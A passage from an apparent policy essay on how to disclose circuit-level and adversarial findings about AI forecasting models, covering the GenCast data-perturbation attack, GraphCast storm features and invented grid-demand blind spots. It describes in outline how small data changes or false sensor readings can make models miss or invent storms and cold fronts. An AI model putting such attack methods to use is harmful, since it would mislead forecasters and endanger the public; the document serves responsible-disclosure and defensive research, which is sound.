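Even so, it is easy to imagine a misuse of the Hurricane Ida experiment, since the same edit can weaken a forecast storm. The argument in *Steering LLMs?* would have applied well to this experiment, because an insider could retrain GraphCast instead of editing it.

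### The GenCast disclosure

Of the seven papers, only the one on attacking GenCast reports a disclosure to a developer. In this April 2025 preprint, Imgrund and colleagues in Berlin show that tiny changes to weather data could make GenCast predict false hurricanes or miss real ones. They write that they have "initiated a responsible disclosure process with the GenCast development team" and hope to work with the developers on new defences. The passage is two sentences long and includes no date for the first contact, no deadline and no reply from Google.

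The same preprint links to the attack code, which Imgrund and colleagues made public to encourage research on the robustness of AI weather models and to let others reproduce their experiments. So although they told the developers, they did not follow coordinated disclosure, in which they would have withheld the details for an agreed period. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, usually gives developers 90 days before it publishes details of a flaw.

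The code improves on earlier attack methods. GenCast starts each forecast from random noise and refines it over many steps. Calculating a gradient through all the steps is impractical, so earlier methods considered only one. Imgrund and colleagues approximated the whole process with a manageable number of steps, using less noise at each one. This made their attack far harder to detect than the older ones.

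Imgrund and colleagues think the attack is beyond most ordinary criminals but might appeal to governments. A government that controls a weather satellite probably wouldn't need the code, because it could rebuild the program from the paper's description. A typical criminal could run the program but would have no satellite. The code is most useful to someone in between, such as an employee of a satellite operator who can alter data but knows little about neural networks. There are probably few such people, but they are the ones a delay in releasing the code would have hindered.

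Waiting is harder to justify than it would be for a software flaw, because there was no patch to wait for and Google could not have recalled the copies of GenCast that people had already downloaded.

A disclosure to Google alone also leaves out most of the people who could act on it. The attack works by altering observations, which Google does not collect. The preprint counts 49 weather satellites run by American agencies, 14 by European ones and 3 by Chinese ones. Satellites supply nearly 90% of the data that weather centres combine into a picture of the atmosphere. The satellite operators could secure their transmissions and the weather centres could check for tampering, but the disclosure passage mentions neither. Warning every operator in confidence would also be awkward, because one of the threats the preprint lists is an operator attacking another country.

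Publishing the attack immediately probably did little harm in April 2025. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had put its first AI model into operation alongside its physics-based one only two months earlier, and few public warnings depended on models like GenCast. Imgrund and colleagues argued that weather services should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they could fully trust their data. Forecasters in Europe and the United States now rely more on such models, so a researcher who found a similar attack today would have more reason to contact weather centres first and agree on a release date for the code.

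### Why weather models are open

Imgrund and colleagues could attack GenCast because Google had published its weights. They write that leading weather models, unlike models in other fields, are generally open because "no significant security concerns have been raised so far". Although their own paper raises such a concern, the defences they suggest are better checks, more robust models and trusted data. They do not ask developers to stop publishing weights, though they expect that closing future models would make attacks much harder.

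Nobody objected to openness, since it raised no security concerns, but developers also had reasons to want it. Secrecy would protect little. GraphCast learned from ERA5, a public record of past weather produced by the European centre, and has only 36.7 million weights, fewer than a third as many as Chronos-2. A well-funded group could train a similar model from the same data. Weather services have also long depended on sharing observations, because no country can observe the whole atmosphere alone. And the developers presented GraphCast and GenCast as scientific results, in *Science* and *Nature* respectively, where other researchers expect to be able to test what they read.

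Public bodies and universities have released models too. The European centre publishes the weights of its AI models. According to Imgrund and colleagues, the model that Anna Allen and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025 is also public. It predicts the weather directly from raw observations. Models of this kind don't have the separate data assimilation step that is the main obstacle to the GenCast attack.

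The scientific benefits have come quickly. MacMillan and Ouellette released their study of GraphCast in December 2025, and by October 2026 at least three other teams had studied the internals of the same model. Tempest and colleagues built a tool for exploring the model's activity, and some of the same researchers later converted the activity of its middle layers back into weather maps. Liu and colleagues describe that work as showing that the forecast improves gradually from layer to layer. Another team found features that track the intensity of atmospheric rivers.

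Liu and colleagues reproduced the cyclone result and showed how much it depends on the autoencoder's random initialization. Nobody outside Google could have made that correction if the weights had been private.

Security research also benefits from open models. If Google had kept GenCast closed, the Berlin team could not have found the attack, and weather centres would have had to rely on Google to look for it. A government with enough money might still have trained its own copy and found the attack.

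Google DeepMind did not withdraw its models in response to the attack. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues could still get GraphCast's code and weights from the company's public repository.

### Closed forecasting models

Some companies keep their forecasting models private. Pandey and colleagues contrast open models such as MOMENT with Nixtla's TimeGPT, which customers use through an online service without seeing the weights.

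This limits what outsiders can learn. Wiliński and colleagues chose MOMENT, Chronos and Moirai partly because all three are fully open. Neither they nor an attacker could have removed layers from TimeGPT or steered it. A dishonest customer could still try an attack that uses only queries, like those Zhang's team tested on other models.

A researcher who finds a flaw in a closed service such as TimeGPT knows whom to tell, and the company can correct the model for every customer at once, which Amazon can't do for downloaded copies of Chronos. But researchers are less likely to find flaws in a closed model, and customers have to trust the company to look for them and admit to them.

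### What the laboratories publish

The large AI laboratories have become more selective about what they publish, mainly for work that could help their competitors. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that, according to current and former staff, Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

The reported motive was competition, so the policy has little to do with whether a finding could help an attacker. A person close to the company told the newspaper that the company still publishes research on security flaws after giving affected companies a chance to fix them. This is ordinary coordinated disclosure, which is stricter than what the Berlin team did with GenCast.

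Google DeepMind offered GraphCast to the public despite the reported embargo. A company can lose little commercially by sharing a small weather model while keeping the design of its main language models secret. If weather forecasting becomes a larger business for Google, it could keep new weather models private for the same commercial reasons, regardless of the security risk.

Anthropic decides what to publish based on subject. In 2023 it said that it generally did not publish research aimed at making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It has continued to publish interpretability research, including the methods and team updates described earlier. In the 2023 debate, Lucius doubted that anyone could maintain this distinction. Anthropic itself decides which category a result belongs to, and outsiders can't see what it has held back.

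Research on forecasting models has benefited greatly from what the laboratories do release. MacMillan and Ouellette took their type of autoencoder from a 2024 paper by researchers at OpenAI. Mishra restarted features that had stopped responding during training, as researchers at Anthropic had done. Khan and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained and released for free, so the method they call dual-use depends on a laboratory's decision to publish.

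New ideas can move between fields quickly. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described language models with most of their connections removed during training, which made their circuits easier to read. MacMillan and Ouellette cited the paper a month later and suggested building weather models the same way. Under a six-month embargo, they could not have read it until May 2026.

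## Applying the rules to a circuit-level finding

No journal, company or public body appears to have written a rule for publishing circuit-level findings about forecasting models. The decisions below apply general rules to three cases, so they are judgements rather than established practice.

Barez and colleagues come closest to offering a rule, though their survey is mainly about language models. They advise researchers to work with the developer to fix a deployed model's failures before publishing a detailed account of the mechanism behind them. They also advise keeping some analyses of safety-critical behaviour private. But they don't think dual-use risk justifies restricting interpretability research itself, because openness lets other people check results and discover failures. They don't say exactly when caution should outweigh openness.

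*Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) describes circuits in a language model that looks for security flaws in computer code. The researchers warn that an attacker could write flawed code that slips past one of the mechanisms they found, but they published anyway because they thought transparency mattered more for a security tool. They recommend that anyone running such a model test it against attacks based on its circuits.

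### Four parts of a paper

A circuit paper makes a scientific claim, for example that a certain component causes a demand model to fail to respond to sudden cold. It may come with code that changes features while the model runs and with a feature dictionary, which is the trained autoencoder and any labels for its features. Some papers also give an input pattern that triggers a failure.

| Part | What an attacker gains | What defenders and other scientists gain | Would someone else soon find it? |
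|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claim | An idea of where to look, and sometimes enough to trade on | A reason to test their own models | Quite possibly if the weights are open, rarely if they are private |
| Feature dictionary | Less computing to do | A way to check the exact feature in the claim | Anyone with the weights can train a similar one, but not the same one |
| Code that changes features | Less programming to do, if they control the running model | A quick way to repeat the experiment or try a repair | A good programmer could rewrite it from the paper |
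| Input that triggers a failure | A ready-made attack, if they can alter the data | A test case, and an example for training detectors | Possibly, by using gradients, if the weights are open |

The trigger is the part most worth withholding, because an attacker can use it without understanding the model at all.

The rules conflict on whether to release code. Shevlane and Dafoe's point that code mainly helps less skilled attackers is a reason to publish the claim and withhold the code. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, lean towards releasing it. They reviewed 80 papers on attacks against language software and defences against those attacks, and found that 36% came without usable code. They argue that missing code hurts defenders more than attackers, because defenders are busy and attackers will always make time to rebuild an attack. They suggest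 that researchers who consider their code too dangerous to release should ask whether to publish the paper at all.

The better rule depends on the likely attacker. Withholding code would hinder a lone employee of a satellite operator far more than an energy trading firm, which can hire a programmer.

The rules also differ on how much it matters that other researchers would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe ignore this, while under Partnership on AI's "evented release" it is a reason to end a delay. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule seems better for deciding whether to withhold a result, and evented release for deciding when to stop withholding it, since secrecy no longer protects anyone once another group has published the result.

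### A storm feature in an open weather model

The first case is close to a real one, in which MacMillan and Ouellette found a cyclone feature in GraphCast. A team that found a similar feature in another open weather model should publish the claim, the dictionary and the code together, without delay.

The feature would help only an attacker who already controlled the running model. It is also not a flaw, so there is no fix to wait for, and a delay in disclosure would have no natural end.

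Access to the original dictionary would help other scientists a good deal. MacMillan and Ouellette raise the possibility that a hurricane feature only detects strongly rotating air at certain latitudes. Their experiments on Hurricane Ida are evidence against this but don't settle it, and other teams could study the question much more easily with the dictionary.

The team should send the paper to the model's developer and to any weather services known to run the model, but it doesn't need to wait for replies. As Shevlane and Dafoe suggest, it could also put extra work into tools that help defenders. For example, it could publish the feature's normal strength during 20 well-known storms. A weather service that has trained the model further can't check its file against the developer's, because its weights have changed. It could instead run its model on the 20 storms and check that the feature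 still responds roughly as it should. This check would take little effort, though it would not expose every doctored copy.

The answer would change if the team also found a trigger. Suppose 40 false ship reports could erase a storm from the forecast, even after a weather centre had combined them with its other data. The team should still publish the feature but withhold the reports. It should first tell the weather centres and the agencies that collect the observations, because they can check incoming data, whereas the researchers in the GenCast disclosure mention telling only the developers. The team should then wait about 90 days, or until the end of the storm season if that is later, before publishing.

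### A blind spot in a grid operator's model

In the second case, a grid operator lets a research team study its private demand model. The team finds a component that detects sudden drops in temperature and a later one that cancels the signal if only one weather station reports the drop. This is usually sensible, because a lone drop often means a broken sensor. But when a cold front reaches one station first, the later component cancels a real signal for several hours, and the model predicts too little demand. The example is invented, though Mishra argues that Chronos also depends heavily on detecting abrupt change.

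A trader who knew about the circuit could profit whenever a front approached. Someone able to falsify readings could keep those from the neighbouring stations artificially warm, further delaying the model's response to the front. Other researchers are unlikely to find the circuit soon, because they don't have the weights. If the operator publishes its forecasts, a trader might notice the pattern of errors without finding its cause.

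The team should tell the operator as soon as it has confirmed the result, because the blind spot is already costing the operator money, whether or not anyone exploits it. Suppose each cold front costs the operator $500,000 in emergency purchases, and a well-informed trader would add $200,000 to that. Keeping the circuit secret would save at most $200,000 per front, while telling the operator could save all $700,000.

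If another company built the model, the team should tell that company next and ask it to warn its other customers. The team can't assume that a warning will spread by itself, because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. For wider problems, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University handles flaws that affect several organisations, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA handles those in critical infrastructure. The report should name the exact version of the model and say when the team plans to publish. Recipients of flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the publication plans to set priorities, but few reporting forms include a question about them.

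Software practice is harder to follow at the next step, because there may be no patch. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) warns that retraining a flawed model is expensive and can cause new problems, and suggests that interpretability could allow more precise repairs. The obvious repair here is to weaken the component that cancels the signal, but that component also protects the model from broken sensors. Weakening it might let an attacker move the forecast with one false reading. It would be safer to leave the model unchanged and have the operator's staff consult a second forecast whenever the temperature drops quickly at any station. They could start doing this within days.

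Lent and colleagues recommend telling affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. That is a reasonable starting point, but the time of year matters more for a demand model than for most software. If the team tells the operator on 1 October, a 90-day delay ends on 30 December, as the coldest weeks begin. The team should wait until spring unless the operator has confirmed that its new rule works.

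The team should then publish the general finding that a demand model treated real cold as a sensor fault, and explain how it found the circuit and how others can test for it. It should leave out the operator's name, the stations and the temperatures. It should also keep the dictionary and code private, because they could reveal details of the operator's model and possibly customer data.

Reviewers would still need to see the evidence. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of failures in language models, describes one way to share it. The researchers published their methods, scoring rules and cleaned-up examples, but kept the full records for the affected companies and for reviewers who agreed to confidentiality. They could also give both groups a cryptographic commitment, which serves the same purpose as the hash of a delayed paper. An auditor could then confirm that everyone received the same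 files.

The rules conflict if the operator does nothing. A software researcher would usually publish the details at the deadline, partly to pressure the company and partly so users can protect themselves. But households can't choose their grid operator's forecasting model, so the details would mostly help traders. Barez and colleagues' advice allows for withholding the details. The best compromise is probably to tell the operator's regulator before the deadline, publish the general claim on time and keep the details private until the operator fixes or replaces the model.

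If the team found evidence that traders were already exploiting the blind spot, it should tell the market regulator at once, and it would have less reason to keep the details secret. The problem would be harder if the operator had built its model on a public one with the same circuit.

### Open models with unknown users

Coordinated disclosure works best when one company controls every copy of a model. Lent and colleagues give the example of researchers who found a way to steal part of a private OpenAI language model. They told OpenAI and published their findings after the company had reduced the risk.

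Suppose the cold-front circuit were in Chronos-2 itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers can't recall open weights or make users install an update, and that anyone who builds on an open model inherits its flaws. Others may also have posted the weights on other websites, where Amazon's warning would not appear.

Lent and colleagues recommend making a best effort to reach the developer. For small developers, they suggest writing to the model paper's authors or posting a notice on the website that hosts the model. Few researchers seem to do even this, since none of the 80 papers they surveyed reported a coordinated disclosure. A public notice also alerts attackers, but researchers have no private way to reach users whom nobody can identify.

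Suppose 400 organisations forecast demand with the model and Amazon knows how to contact 60 of them. During a private 90-day delay, the 60 can prepare, but the other 340 remain exposed and don't know it. If 200 of those would act on a public warning, every extra month of delay keeps them from preparing. A long delay makes sense only if attackers are unlikely to find the circuit themselves and the 60 include nearly all the large grid operators.

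A delay of about 30 days therefore seems better than 90. Amazon could use that time to test a correction, and the known users could add their own checks. The team should then publish a warning and a simple test for the blind spot, but no ready-made false readings. The test would reveal roughly what is wrong, but users the team doesn't know about couldn't check for the problem without it.

The warning should include a step users can take the same day, such as comparing the forecast with another model's during a cold front. Lent and colleagues cite a security company's finding that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. Attacks on a demand forecast would probably come more slowly, because the attacker has to wait for the right weather or get access to the data.

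Even FLARE-AI, the reporting tool built by Longpre and colleagues, can't reach a small utility that downloaded the model two years ago and never told anyone. As a subject for future work, Longpre and colleagues list flaws that spread when people train an existing model further.

### A tool for finding blind spots in any model

In the third case, a team writes a program that takes the weights of any forecasting model and lists circuits that make it ignore certain inputs. The team should publish the method and the program, but first give the developers of widely used open models about 30 days with the program.

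The delay is necessary because releasing the program would in effect publish every blind spot it can find in an open model. Anyone could run it on Chronos-2 the next day. The team itself should run the program on the main open models, report any serious results to the models' developers, and use harmless examples in the paper.

For private models, the tool favours defenders, because an operator can run it on its own weights, which an attacker doesn't have. Without the tool, many operators could not do the work, because current interpretability methods require specialised software and deep knowledge of models' internals, as *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* points out.

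The rules conflict here. The researchers who proposed differential publishing were most cautious about general insights, while Marius thought that general methods favour defenders. For forecasting models, Marius's view fits better, since a better demand model is rarely dangerous. The best argument against release, from Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, is that an easy tool lets less skilled people carry out attacks. But those people would still need the weights and a way to alter the data or trade on the errors.

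The answer would change if the tool needed only a model's inputs and outputs, which is a realistic possibility. *TimeSAE* (2026) describes a method that explains forecasts without access to the weights and works on Chronos-2 and Toto. The method doesn't trace circuits, but a similar tool that found blind spots would let any customer of a private forecasting service search for them. The team should then give the companies that run such services the full 90 days to check their models and watch for customers who send suspicious series of queries. If the tool also generated false data to exploit each blind spot, the team should leave that function out of the public version.

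The tool could also mislead its intended users. A utility that runs it and finds nothing may conclude that its model has no blind spots. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined. The tool should therefore report that it found no such circuit among, say, the most influential 10% of components, and let users decide whether that coverage is enough.

### What withholding costs replication

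Many circuit-level findings may turn out to be wrong or incomplete, and withholding any part of a paper makes this harder to discover. The dictionary matters most, because a new autoencoder may not contain the same feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often this happens in GPT-2. They trained 96 autoencoders that differed only in their random start. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match, X, and estimated the probability that the feature would reappear:

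p = X / 95

The average was about 0.75. Most features reappeared in nearly every autoencoder or in almost none.

Suppose a paper names a feature but its authors withhold the dictionary. A researcher who trains one new autoencoder will fail to find an average feature about one time in four. For a feature with p = 0.05, the search will fail 95 times in 100, even if the original result was correct. If the search fails, the researcher can't tell whether the paper was wrong or the new autoencoder divided the model's activity differently. With the original dictionary, the researcher could test the exact feature.

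Withholding the dictionary might hinder attackers less than it hinders scientists. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing the features that reappear reliably hurt GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. An attacker could therefore probably find a powerful feature again without the dictionary, but a scientist checking a surprising claim about an unstable feature probably could not. This evidence comes from a language model, and forecasting models may differ.

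Training a new dictionary can also require a lot of data and storage. MacMillan and Ouellette collected 2.39 billion lists of 512 numbers from each layer of GraphCast, or about 4.9 terabytes per layer at four bytes per number. A government could easily handle that much data, but it might be too much for a student.

Access to the code matters because small mistakes in it can change a result. Mishra reports that the first version of the program for labelling Chronos features had a wiring bug and labelled none of them. Readers know about the bug only because Mishra mentions it, and without the code they can't look for others.

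Later work can show that even a careful explanation is incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe three accounts, published in 2023, 2024 and 2025, of how small networks learn a type of mathematical operation. The second team argued that the first account was incomplete, and the third found that both were. The later teams could improve on the earlier work because it was public.

A rough calculation shows how this uncertainty should affect the decision. Let r be the probability that a finding is correct, H the harm from publishing it if it is correct, and C the cost to other people if it is wrong and nobody corrects it. Withholding is worthwhile only if

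rH > (1 − r)C.

If r is 0.5, the harm has to be greater than the damage from an uncorrected mistake to justify withholding. If r is 0.9, the harm only has to be greater than one-ninth of that damage. The formula leaves out the value of a correct finding to other researchers, and including it would weaken the case for withholding.

A team with a risky but uncertain result should therefore have someone repeat it privately before deciding. In the grid operator's case, a second team could sign the same agreement, train a new autoencoder and test whether the circuit cancels the cold signal. Meanwhile, the first team should tell the operator about the suspected blind spot, since consulting a second forecast does little harm if the finding turns out to be wrong. The operator should wait for the second team's result before changing the model.
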